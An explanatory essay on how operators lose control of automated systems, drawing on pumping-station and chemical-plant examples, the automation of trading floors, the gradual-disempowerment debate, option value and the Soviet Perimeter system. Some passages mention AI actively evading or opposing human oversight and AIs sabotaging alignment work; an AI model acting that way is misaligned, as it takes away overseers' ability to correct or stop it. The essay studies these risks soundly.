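# Irreversible Abdication of Human Control over Automated Systems

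## What it means to control an automated system, and when control is lost for good

Human control over an automated system is the operator's ability to change what the system does while it runs. The operator is the people responsible for the system, or the organisation they work for. An intervention is any human act that stops, overrides, corrects or replaces the system. Operators that rely on being able to intervene when something goes wrong include trading firms, power companies, armies and users of AI agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out many steps towards a goal with limited human direction). Operators can lose this ability without ever deciding to give it up. Irreversible abdication is the extreme case, in which an operator has handed over a task, has no working way to take it back, and no longer has any realistic means of creating one.

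Most documented losses of control are much milder than irreversible abdication. People use "loss of control" for both an hour-long lockout and a permanent one, so "control" needs a definition first.

Engineers usually use "control" to mean steering some output towards a desired value. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it more broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, a delivery company is in control if its parcels reliably arrive and it can reroute them when bad weather closes a road, even though its drivers steer the trucks. Handing a task to a driver or a machine is therefore not in itself a loss of control. A claim that someone has lost control is incomplete unless it specifies who lost it and at what level, because a driver can lose control of a truck while the company keeps control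 of its deliveries.

### Five conditions for a successful intervention

Control in this sense runs through a loop of sensing, deciding and acting, and Chin and colleagues show with their truck driver that each part can fail alone. The sun blinds him; or he sees the obstacle but is too drunk to steer round it; or he decides to brake and the brakes fail. For a person supervising a machine it helps to cut the loop a little finer, into five conditions:

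1. Someone notices the fault.
2. Someone understands it well enough to choose a response.
3. The response can take effect before the harm does.
4. A means of intervening exists, works, and is within reach of a person with the authority to use it.
5. The operator can bear the cost of using it.

An intervention succeeds only if all five conditions hold at once. If each holds 90% of the time, given that the ones before it held, the intervention succeeds with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A flawless stop mechanism (the technical means of halting the system) raises that only to 0.9⁴, or about 66%. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic explains why a better off switch often helps less than expected.

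Noticing a problem depends on instruments, which can fail along with the rest of the system. Before Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, ice crystals blocked its airspeed sensors and made its speed readings unreliable. Noticing something also doesn't guarantee understanding it. The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. That failure was in the software, but human supervisors can also see something without knowing what it is.

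How much an operator must understand before intervening is debatable. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a sequence of detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening, but add that a system can be shut down as a precaution after a warning signal, before anyone knows the cause. That works when stopping is safe, but often it isn't. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act physically, gives the example of a robot that is balancing, supporting a person or holding a hazardous object, where an immediate stop may itself cause harm. The operator therefore has to understand more before intervening when stopping is less safe.

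According to the survey, an emergency stop gives little protection to an operator who lacks information, training, physical access or time. Unclear authority can be as bad as a broken switch, because when control passes between human and machine without an explicit handover, each may wait for the other to act.

People most easily forget that control also requires being able to cope with the consequences of a shutdown, since nothing is visibly broken when this condition fails. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation may keep both the legal authority and the physical access to shut a system down, yet have no workable way to carry on afterwards. The 1986 Challenger disaster was similar, though it involved no runaway automation. Engineers had identified the danger that the O-ring seals would fail in the cold, and managers could have postponed the launch, but they went ahead under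 schedule pressure.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) names four conditions for an effective overseer: causal power (some available action would avert the risk), epistemic access (the overseer knows the risk is imminent and which action would help), self-control (the overseer can perform the action) and fitting intentions (the overseer wants to). The five conditions used here divide epistemic access into noticing and understanding, because each depends on different equipment and training. Time and cost are separate conditions because they can fail even when the switch works and the overseer is able to use it. Intention is the one thing the five conditions handle badly. They cover a supervisor who would lose a bonus by stopping the line, since that is a cost, but not a supervisor who doesn't care.

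Having a human supervise a system when some of the conditions for control are missing can be worse than openly automating the task. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but cannot prevent it.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for how much control a person has over a machine come from the debate about weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorts robotic weapons by human involvement. With a human in the loop, the weapon can select targets and use force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it acts without human input. The terms also apply to other automated systems. A person in the loop must approve an action before the system takes it, a person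 on the loop can veto the action, and a person out of the loop can do neither.

In practice, approval and veto differ in what happens when the human does nothing. If the human is asleep, overloaded or looking at another screen, a system that needs approval waits, while a system subject to veto carries on. Which is safer depends on the task. Requiring approval stops an automated gun from firing while no one is paying attention, but it can also cause a flood if a pump has to wait for permission to start.

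The labels also overstate how much control the human has. The C-RAM is an American land-based gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, and according to a US Army publication, a human operator certifies each target. Human Rights Watch contrasted this with an account by P. W. Singer, a writer on robotic warfare, who says the human really has only a veto, has half a second to use it, and seldom wants to challenge what looks like the machine's better judgement. That reluctance is a case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it. South Korea's SGR-1 sentry gun could not fire without a human command when Human Rights Watch described it in 2012, but an engineering journal had reported that it also had an automatic mode, which suggests that the need for a human command could be switched off.

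For such reasons Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a human was nominally on the loop but supervised it too little to matter. The US Defense Department drew the line elsewhere. According to a Human Rights Watch (2013) review, the department's 2012 directive had a separate term for human-supervised weapons but also placed them within the wider class of "autonomous weapon systems". Human Rights Watch was campaigning for a ban, so a broad definition served its purpose, but half a second is very little time to exercise judgement however the gun is classified.

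A whole system rarely fits just one of these positions. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which of four functions to automate, and how far: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can set each function anywhere between manual and fully automatic. An older and still popular scale, by Sheridan and Verplank, has ten levels on a single line, so more automation always means less human control. Sheridan later expressed some concern that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

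The separate settings matter a good deal for intervention. Suppose a manager approves every payment based only on a summary written by software. The manager does decide whether each payment is made, but has no other information that would reveal an error in the summary.

### Delegation and abdication

Delegation means handing a task or decision to a system while keeping a working way to take it back, whereas abdication means handing it over without one, whether or not anyone intended this. The two may look identical on the day of the handover, with the same software and the same contract clause allowing the operator to withdraw. For Sienicki and Sienicki, the question is whether the delegation can be reversed in practice, and a nominal right to reverse it is not enough to show that. Delegation can also become abdication years later without any further decision, for instance because the staff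 who once did the work have lost the skill.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses a related distinction from the International AI Safety Report, between passive and active loss of control. In a passive loss, people delegate important decisions because they trust the system or because competitors are doing so, and the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. In an active loss, the system itself behaves in ways that evade or oppose human oversight. The paper reviews evidence only of active loss. Abdication is a form of passive loss, and it can happen even if the system spends years doing exactly what its operator asked. The two kinds can also compound each other, since a system that resists correction is harder to stop when nobody can manage without it.

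### Brief, repairable and permanent loss

"Irreversible" can describe a consequence or a transfer of control. A missile launch can't be undone, but the crew may still control the launcher and be able to hold back the next missile. A transfer of control can be irreversible before it has hurt anyone, if nobody can take control back. Confusing the two leads people to treat a terrible accident as proof that humans have lost control for good, or to see no problem with a system that runs smoothly but that no one could now replace.

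A better way to grade a loss is by what recovery would take:

- A loss is brief if the operator regains control with the people, equipment and procedures already to hand.
- It is repairable if recovery is possible but the operator must first rebuild or buy something that is missing, such as skills, machinery or another supplier.
- It is permanent if no realistic means of restoring human control remains.

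The grade of a loss of control doesn't depend on how much damage it causes or how long it lasts. The trading firm Knight Capital lost control of its order software for about 45 minutes in 2012. It never recovered the money it lost, but it did regain control of the software.

The wording for permanent loss follows a test from Sienicki and Sienicki. They were writing about the possibility that humanity as a whole might permanently lose influence over the course of civilisation, perhaps through the slow build-up of dependence that others call gradual disempowerment. Their test requires both the loss of meaningful influence and the permanent absence of realistic means to restore it. Dependence alone does not meet this test, and neither does a finite interruption. Failure to recover by some date does not show that the loss is permanent, so anyone who claims permanence has to explain why no realistic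 means of recovery will become available.

The one difficulty in applying the test to a single operator is that Sienicki and Sienicki set no threshold for what counts as "realistic". A technically sound remedy may cost more than the operator will ever have, yet be well within the means of a national government. Anyone who judges that control is permanently lost should therefore state whose resources they are assuming, consistent with Chin and colleagues' point that control always belongs to someone in particular.

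Published definitions disagree on whether loss of control has to be irreversible. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found in *The Loss of Control Playbook* that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI allows for recovery, whereas the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, describe loss of control as having no clear path back. Even this stricter wording is weaker than the test above, because a path back can exist without being clear.

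Stix and colleagues propose a scale with three degrees of loss of control, based on severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). "Deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, with human extinction as the example. The scale suits a government ranking national threats, but it is less useful to an individual operator because it has no category for a loss that is permanent but small. When they plotted twelve scenarios from the literature, they also used economic impact as a proxy for both severity and persistence, which makes it hard for the graph to show a case where one is high and the other low. Abdication can be such a case, because control can be beyond recovery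 when no harm has occurred yet.

### A worked example: the pumping station

Suppose one automated pumping station keeps a low-lying town dry. Rainwater runs into an underground chamber, a sensor measures the level, and a controller starts and stops three pumps. One engineer is on call at home. The chamber has 600 cubic metres to spare, and in heavy rain 10 cubic metres flow in every minute, so the streets begin to flood after an hour if the pumps are off. One night the sensor sticks at a low reading, so the controller leaves the pumps off.

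A separate float switch sets off an alarm after 15 minutes. The engineer spends 10 minutes working out that the low reading must be wrong, 25 driving to the station and 5 starting the pumps by hand. The pumps are running after 55 minutes, soon enough to keep the streets dry.

Any one of four changes could make this response fail. If the alarm takes its reading from the same sensor as the controller, nobody notices the problem until there is water in the road. If the engineer trusts the screen over the rain on the window, they assume the alarm is false and go back to bed. If the rain is 50% heavier, the chamber fills in 40 minutes and the response comes 15 minutes too late, even though every step worked. If the hand switch sends its signal through the controller, the engineer may get there in time and find that the switch does nothing.

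The cost of manual operation takes longer to become a problem. Running the pumps by hand might need two people on site around the clock until a new sensor arrives in three weeks, and the town employs only one. The engineer keeps the streets from flooding that night, but in the morning the council puts the faulty controller back in charge because the town has no fallback, meaning other people and equipment that can do the work.

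Requiring a human to approve every pump start would make matters worse, because the pumps would sit idle while the engineer slept. The town does better to treat the functions separately. It can automate the measuring and the pump starts, give the engineer a veto over both, and let only a person decide whether to open a sluice that would flood a farmer's field to save the high street.

If the pumps have a working hand switch, the stuck sensor causes a brief loss of control, even if water gets into a cellar and permanently destroys the parish records. If the town has removed the hand switches and the last engineer who could run the pumps manually has retired, the town can still regain control, but it will need a budget, a contractor and some months of training.

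It is surprisingly hard to construct an example of a permanent loss of control. If nobody could switch off a pumping station's controller, even for an hour, without flooding the town, the town could still build a second station next door and connect the drains to that instead. To call the loss permanent, someone would have to show that the town could not do this, that no neighbouring authority or national government could make it possible, and that none of this would change. If the council has waited nine years for the money to build the station, that shows only that the loss has lasted nine years so far.

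## How delegation becomes impossible to reverse

Operators seldom choose to make an automated system irreversible. They make smaller choices, each of which saves money or improves a service, and at some point the way back is gone. The usual sequence has five steps:

1. An operator automates a task because the machine does it better or more cheaply.
2. The fallback falls idle, and the operator cuts it because it costs money and produces nothing.
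3. Customers, suppliers and other systems adjust to the speed, volume and price that the automation makes possible.
4. Competitors automate as well, so an operator that went back would lose business to them.
5. The exit cost, meaning everything it would take in money, time and lost service to stop relying on the system, passes what anyone will pay.

The steps overlap, and an operator can stop at any of them. Removing the fallback is enough to turn delegation into abdication, but this can usually be repaired. The later steps make the repair so expensive that nobody carries it out.

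### How a plant loses its manual crew

Suppose 40 people know how to run a chemical plant by hand when its owner automates it. Each year 15% of those who remain retire or leave, and the owner doesn't replace them, because the machine now does their job. Manual running needs 12 people. After n years, 40 × 0.85ⁿ of them are left:

| Years since automation | People who can run the plant by hand |
|---|---|
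| 0 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 28.9 |
| 4 | 20.9 |
| 6 | 15.1 |
| 7 | 12.8 |
| 8 | 10.9 |
| 10 | 7.9 |
| 15 | 3.5 |

The number falls below 12 in the eighth year, when a worker retires, but the plant's output stays the same and no alarm sounds. A manager who asked at the end of each year whether the plant could still run by hand would have been told "yes" for the first seven years. Each decision not to hire was also sensible on its own, since the new recruit would have had nothing to do.

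The owner could have kept the crew at 12 by replacing 15% of them each year, which would have taken only about two recruits a year. In the eighth year the plant is only one or two people short, so the loss is easy to repair if anyone notices it. By the fifteenth year the owner has to find eight or nine people, and only three or four are left to train them.

Some of the example's assumptions favour the owner. It assumes that people who haven't touched the controls for seven years can still use them, but studies of skill decay give good reason to doubt this. It also assumes that everyone is available. If a quarter of the crew is ill, on holiday or asleep at any given time, the plant needs 16 people on staff and runs short in the sixth year. But the owner could call the retired operators, which might add a few years.

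Skills can start to decline before a task is automated. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), a paper about how society might come to depend on AI, calls this anticipatory disinvestment. Once people expect a task to be automated, firms have less reason to train anyone for it and young people have less reason to learn it. The shortage of skilled people then becomes an argument for automating. This is plausible, but the paper includes no measurements of it.

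### Why the exit cost keeps rising

Rehiring the crew may soon be the smallest part of the cost of returning to manual operation. Suppose the plant made 100 tonnes a day by hand and makes 250 with automation, and a factory next door has expanded to use all of it. Going back would leave the factory 150 tonnes short every day. The plant's owner may not know how large that loss would be, because another company would bear it.

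Social scientists use the term path dependence when earlier choices narrow later ones, until one choice is "locked in" and hard to reverse. According to Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, lock-in often owes less to better technology than to sunk costs, organisational routines and the need to coordinate with everyone else. Railway gauges are the classic case. An Act of Parliament settled Britain's "gauge war" in 1846, and in the United States the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one gauge to replace more than twenty established ones. After that, every new mile of track made another change more expensive. But the American switch also shows that a locked-in choice can be undone if someone has enough power and reason to do it.

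Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, put this into a simple model. An organisation sends each task to whichever person or machine has the highest utility U, where

U = q/c + ηm.

Here q is the quality of the work, c is its cost, m is how well the worker or machine fits with everything around it, and η is the weight given to that fit. The fit improves with use. Suppose people score 1.0 on quality per unit of cost and the machine scores 1.2, with no difference in fit at the start. People would have to raise their quality per unit of cost by 20% to match the machine. Some years later, the machine's quality per unit of cost is still 1.2, but the rest of the organisation has adapted to it, which adds 0.5 to its total score. People have no such bonus, so they would now have to improve by 70%.

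The model's numbers are invented, and Shu and Wei have no data on how large the fit bonus is in practice. Their conclusion that tasks concentrate in one place also requires the leading option to keep its advantage for long enough. The model still helps show what an organisation leaves out of its calculations. Shu and Wei describe a competing institution as minimising the cost of human review, AI work and delay. This leaves out option value, the worth of still being able to change course, so an idle fallback looks entirely wasteful.

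People who benefit from a system can make it politically as well as practically difficult to remove. Jedlička imagines that employees, suppliers and investors who depend on AI could become a bloc of "AI-loyalists" who defend it and make further dependence seem normal. This is speculative for AI, but people who depend on a factory or an army base often resist its closure.

People can also become willing to pay more. An owner who refuses to spend a year's profit on a manual crew might do so after an explosion, so an exit cost that is too high today may become acceptable later.

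### From trading floors to electronic markets

Financial exchanges have gone through most of this sequence within one working lifetime, and the change is well documented. Trading used to depend on human market makers, who were always ready to buy and sell so that others could find someone to trade with. On futures exchanges, traders stood in pits and shouted or signalled their bids, a method known as open outcry. Computers now do nearly all of this work.

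A contest between Frankfurt and London shows how strong competitive pressure can be. In November 1990 the Deutsche Terminbörse (DTB) and London's Liffe exchange began to compete for trade in German government bond futures, according to Euromoney's *Future exchanges sorry Liffe says DTB*. The DTB was all-electronic, while Liffe's traders worked in open-outcry pits, according to Euromoney's *Chicago exchanges stand tall once more*. Liffe dominated for years and still had about 70% of the market in the summer of 1997. By March 1998 its share was about 30%, and The Independent soon reported that it had fallen to 19%. Liffe, which had used open outcry for most of its 16 years, now planned its own electronic system, The Independent reported.

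The share probably moved so suddenly because traders want to be where other traders are. Each trader who leaves a pit makes it less useful to those who remain, so a lead that has lasted seven years can disappear in one. But this was a single contract, and fees or German banks' loyalty to a German exchange, rather than screens, may explain part of the swing.

Regulation helped to bring about the change in American shares. The SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), a review by the US markets regulator, says that people on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) traded its listed shares mostly by hand until October 2006. Older rules had stopped faster venues from trading past a better price that someone on the floor was offering. In 2005 the SEC removed this protection for manual quotes, which nearly everyone who commented on the rule considered badly outdated. The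 SEC gives these figures for NYSE-listed shares before and after:

| | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| NYSE's share of the trading | 79.1% (January) | 25.1% (October) |
| NYSE's average time to execute a small order | 10.1 seconds (January) | 0.7 seconds (October) |
| Shares traded per day, all venues | 2.1 billion | 5.9 billion (to October) |
| Trades per day, all venues | 2.9 million | 22.1 million (to October) |
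| Average size of a trade | 724 shares | 268 shares (to October) |

A total of 22.1 million trades in a trading day of six and a half hours is more than 900 a second. A new kind of market maker had also appeared, trading firms that sent huge numbers of electronic orders and cancelled most of them. The SEC distinguished these firms from the specialists who had done the job on the floor.

The automated market has kept growing. *Monthly Equities and Options Market Metrics and Trends* (2026), from SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, counted 20.0 billion shares a day in February 2026. That figure covers all US shares, so it isn't directly comparable with the SEC's. The report also counted 17 exchanges, more than 30 alternative trading systems and over 200 other venues, with nearly half of all volume traded away from the exchanges. Rosenblatt's *US Securities Volumes* put the 2025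 average at 17.58 billion shares a day, almost 45% more than in 2024. Returning trading to people would mean staffing hundreds of venues, nearly all of which have no trading floor.

Meanwhile the futures exchanges were closing their pits. Globex, the electronic platform of the Chicago futures exchange CME, handled its first trades in 1992, according to DTN's *Open-Outcry Trade Falls Silent* (2021). CME Group (2015) announced that it would close most of its futures pits by July 2015 because open outcry had fallen to 1% of its futures volume. Thirteen pits stayed open, but a year later CME Group (2016) decided to close its New York floor too, where options trading had shrunk to 0.3% of the company's energy and metals volume.

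When CME closed its 11 remaining pits because of the pandemic in March 2020, about 450 people were still on the Chicago floor on most days, according to Hoosier Ag Today's *CME Group Permanently Closing Physical Trading Pits*. In May 2021 CME Group (2021) said that the temporary closure would be permanent, except for one pit for interest-rate options, which had reopened the previous August. The pits that CME retired were therefore already out of use.

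This is good evidence that operators cut an alternative once it falls idle, but cutting an emergency reserve isn't quite the same. CME ran the pits as a second way to trade and had not promised to keep them in case the computers failed.

The pandemic also tested how much people on a trading floor still contributed. The NYSE suspended floor trading on 23 March 2020 and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor* (2020), reopened the floor on 26 May. *Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) compared changes in trading in the affected shares with those in a control group. Without the floor, the gap between buying and selling prices widened and pricing errors grew. The University at Buffalo (2023), where Roesch works, put the increase in pricing errors at 2% to 6%.

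So the floor traders were useful, even though algorithms already dominated the market. Investors bore the cost of their absence. The closure caused no significant drop in the NYSE's market share, however, according to *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?*, a Reuters story in Lincoln Daily News. The NYSE reopened its floor anyway, but an exchange that considered only market share would have had little reason to.

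The transfer is close to permanent, though people still do some of the trading. In 2026 CME Group's *SOFR options the new criteria to hedge interest rate risk* still listed open outcry as one way to trade options on a benchmark interest rate. A government could in principle order its markets to slow to a pace people can handle, but volume would fall to a small fraction of today's and much of the business would move abroad. The cost can only be guessed, because no one has tried to go back.

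The handover of one task, matching buyers with sellers by hand, became nearly impossible to reverse, but society kept control of the markets after the floor traders lost their work. Exchanges and regulators can still halt trading, and many customers got better service. One person quoted by DTN said that the pits had been nothing but a pain for most retail customers outside the city.

### Could a whole society lose control this way?

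The owner of a plant, an exchange or even a country can ask for outside help, but humanity as a whole has no one to ask, so a loss of control at that scale is the most plausible candidate for a permanent one. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it could happen through a process they call gradual disempowerment, without a sudden leap in AI capabilities or any AI seeking power.

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests reasonably well, though far from perfectly, partly because people steer them deliberately by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. The larger reason, in its account, is that these systems can't run without people. A company needs workers, who then spend their wages. A government needs taxpayers, and soldiers who might refuse an order. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed. If AI takes over the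 work, the systems no longer need people, and there is less pressure on them to serve human interests.

Companies would hand more decisions to AI because it is faster and cheaper. It is also easier to expand, since a firm can copy software but has to train each new employee for years. Companies that insisted on close human supervision would lose to those that didn't. People would earn less from work, so their spending would have less influence over what gets made. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but control a shrinking share of a growing economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses can outbid them.

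The paper's precedent for governments is the "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might likewise have less reason to listen to voters. If it also used AI in its police and army, it would depend less on people who could disobey orders. In culture, ideologies that destroyed their own communities of believers have usually died out with them, but such an ideology might survive if machines could keep spreading it.

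These changes would reinforce one another. Businesses that profit from replacing people would use some of the money to influence politicians and public opinion. Some remedies could move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits and gives everyone an income, people keep their purchasing power but come to depend on the state, just when the state has stopped depending on them. People as a group could lose the ability to choose a different direction even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

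The evidence for this argument is uneven. Competitors did force an operator to automate in the case of Bund futures, and the governments of rentier states do need their citizens less. But the central claim, that society stops serving people once it no longer needs them, has never been tested. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century. This fits their view that economies have always needed people, but it also means nobody has seen what happens to a modern economy that doesn't need them.

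Studies of how people use AI today don't settle the matter either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in real use of language models, such as users ending up with distorted beliefs or value judgements that aren't their own. It describes gradual disempowerment as more permanent, structural and pervasive than what it studied. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it, even in discussions limited to military AI.

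### Objections and replies

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of self-described rough notes on the paper, offers the most detailed criticism. It accepts that people may stop earning wages, but points out that some of them will still own the capital. If AIs aren't paid, all income goes to human owners. If they are paid, competition between easily copied AIs could push their wages down to subsistence level, and governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. A small number of people might end up with most of the wealth, but it would still belong to humans. The economist Tyler Cowen similarly objects that people will own the AIs and therefore control them.

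The blogger Zvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, replies to Cowen that ownership won't ensure control. An AI that has to wait for its owner's approval is slower than one that doesn't, so owners who want to win will let their AIs act alone. The critic can answer that an owner can leave an AI unsupervised and still keep the money it makes. That answer depends on the AI reliably handing the money over and acting on its owner's wishes when asked, so the disagreement about property is largely about alignment, meaning how well AI systems do what people want.

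Some historical cases support the paper's defenders. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, pointed out that the English aristocracy owned the land and had political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings who once owned everything became figureheads. These cases show that owning the old economy doesn't guarantee a share in the new one. But the aristocrats lost out to other people, and they might have done better with an adviser who told them to buy railway shares. The critic expects AI to give owners that kind of advice.

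The critic also questions how, under the theory, the leaders of the United States and China or the heads of the main AI companies would lose control. There are few of them, they deal with each other repeatedly, and if alignment is solved they can ask a truthful AI where events are heading. The critic guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Zvi is much less hopeful about coordination. He argues that if countries can't agree to pause AI development, they will find it even harder to agree on limits to its use.

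The critic also tried to build the strongest version of the case and found it more convincing than expected. In it, about 20 companies build advanced AI, and hundreds more adapt it into products. Customers prefer AIs that flatter them and play down distant dangers. People adopt beliefs that excuse what they are doing, and those who stay cautious control less and less. The story is coherent, but it relies on AI staying somewhat misaligned for a long time. The critic doubts that this can last, because millions of capable AIs working on alignment would either solve it or sabotage the work, and sabotage would bring back the familiar danger of AI that seeks power.

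Even if the critic is right, most people would have little reason to be relieved. If a few dozen owners ran the world, humans would still be in control, but nearly everyone alive would have lost their share of that control.

The critic adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be very good, since people are often selfish and incompetent. That may be true, but whether the handover would turn out well is a separate question from whether people could take the decisions back if they changed their minds.

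Jedlička objects that the theory treats people as onlookers. It includes the feedback that speeds up disempowerment but leaves out the feedback that would slow it, such as political conflict and organised resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the early 1830s, and Hollywood writers more recently went on strike for rules on AI. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different laws, so a uniform worldwide loss of influence seems unlikely.

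Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect AI-equipped security forces to make protest less effective, and countries that limit AI to fall behind those that don't. Jedlička's own examples are mixed, since the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The history of the trading floors gives some support to both positions. Competition between exchanges depended on policy, since American regulators had protected manual quotes and then chose to stop, but almost everyone who commented wanted them to make that choice.

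The critic also argues that gradual change should leave time to respond, and suggests leaving much of the work until the problem is better understood and AI can help. Others worry that people may lose control well before any harm occurs. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* warns that small reductions in human control might go undetected until people have already given up their authority. Zvi quotes an estimate by the researcher known as Davidad that an irrecoverable loss of control might be one to five years away, while human extinction would take 10 to 20 years. Those figures are one person's judgement, but the two events can be years apart.

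The chemical plant gives some support to each side. Its owner passed the threshold without noticing, but could have caught the shortage by counting the operators once a year and fixed it with one or two recruits. For society, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures like AI's share of national income, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. They list it as an open research question how far any of these could go before human influence is critically compromised, so no one yet knows what number would correspond to the plant's 12.

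## Deciding what to delegate and keeping a way back

A way back to human control is easiest to keep before an operator switches a system on. The people who do the work are still there, no customer depends on the machine's speed yet, and the operator can still refuse a contract that would make leaving hard. But this is also when the operator knows least about how the system will behave. Economists can estimate the value of flexibility under such uncertainty, and that value can justify a fallback that looks wasteful.

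### What it is worth to be able to change course

Option value depends on how much someone can still learn before committing. Arrow and Fisher (1974) developed the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. A valley left wild this year can still be flooded for a reservoir next year, but the original valley can't be restored after flooding. Anyone who floods it now gives up the chance to use what they would have learned by waiting. According to the OECD, that chance matters only when there is uncertainty, an irreversible step and an opportunity to learn.

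Scrapping a fallback can be a step of this kind. Suppose an automated system saves its operator 10 a year, but there is a one-in-five chance that the operator will learn at the end of year one that the system will cost 60 in year two instead. If the operator scraps its fallback at once, it has to run the system in both years. Keeping the fallback through year one costs 5 but lets the operator switch the system off before year two starts.

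| | Year one | Year two, if all is well (80%) | Year two, if not (20%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrap the fallback at once | 10 | 10 | −60 | 6 |
| Keep it for year one | 5 | 10 | 0 | 13 |

The fallback more than pays for itself, even though the operator uses it only one time in five. With these costs, it is worth keeping as long as the chance of a bad year is above 5/60, or one in 12.

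An analyst who works with averages will get this decision wrong by ignoring that the operator will know more in a year's time. On average, running the system in year two brings in 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4, so the best fixed plan that keeps the fallback is to switch the system off after a year whatever happens. That plan yields 5 and scrapping the fallback yields 6, so the analyst scraps it. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that "generations of benefit/cost analysts, including the present author" have made the same mistake.

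Fisher's formula gives the size of the mistake. If B is the benefit in year two, with the system either on or off, then

option value = E[max(B_on, B_off)] − max(E[B_on], E[B_off]).

The first term is the average value when the operator learns what year two holds before choosing, which is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The second term is the best average value when the operator must choose without knowing, which is 0. The option value is therefore 8, the difference between the 13 and the analyst's 5. It can never be negative, because choosing with more information can't do worse on average than choosing with less. It also doesn't depend on the operator disliking risk. Fisher shows that it is mathematically the same as the value of being able to postpone an investment, which financial economists compare to an option to buy a share at a fixed price.

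The expected total of 13 assumes that the operator notices the trouble during year one and that the fallback works when needed. If k is the probability that both hold in a bad case, the expected total is 1 + 12k, and the fallback is worth keeping only if k is above 5/12, or about 42%. With a 60% chance of spotting the trouble in time and a 60% chance that the fallback works, k is 36% and the expected total is 5.3. That operator would do better to scrap the fallback than to keep it as it is, and better still to improve it.

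Automation also differs from the valley in how people learn. In the environmental model, people learn more about the valley's value whether or not anyone builds. Operators learn most about an automated system by running it, so they may learn very little by postponing the decision. That favours switching the system on while the fallback still exists, and scrapping the fallback later, if at all.

A larger gap in the theory is its assumption that the chance of a bad year is one in five whatever the operator does. When an opponent is watching, being able to change one's mind can be a weakness, and an operator may have good reason to give up that ability.

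### Why Soviet planners wanted automatic retaliation

Perimeter, a Soviet system for launching nuclear missiles after an attack had killed the country's leaders, is the best-known attempt to arrange a decision that nobody at the top could later take back. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, pieced together how it worked from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it, and American officials confirmed key details:

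1. In a crisis, the general staff sends a radio station near Moscow a message that contains part of the codes for unlocking the missiles. The station can now act without further orders.
2. Devices at the station check whether communication with the general staff has broken off and whether nuclear weapons are exploding nearby.
3. If both have happened, the station transmits a launch order to special rockets up to 600 miles away.
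4. Those rockets fly over the missile fields for about half an hour and send the order to fire directly to the missiles.

Silo crews have no part in the launch and couldn't refuse it. The Soviets tested the chain on 13 November 1984, when a command rocket from Kapustin Yar relayed the launch order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a test area in Kamchatka.

The motive was fear of "decapitation", a surprise strike that would leave the missiles intact but nobody alive to order their use. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, described the timing in a 1992 interview printed in Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*. Satellites could detect an American launch about 30 minutes before impact, but commanders treated an attack as confirmed only when radar had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before the first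 explosion. The leaders might need more than 10 of those minutes to decide, and their order would then reach every launch site in 13 seconds. Faster machinery could hardly help, because people needed nearly all the remaining time to make the decision.

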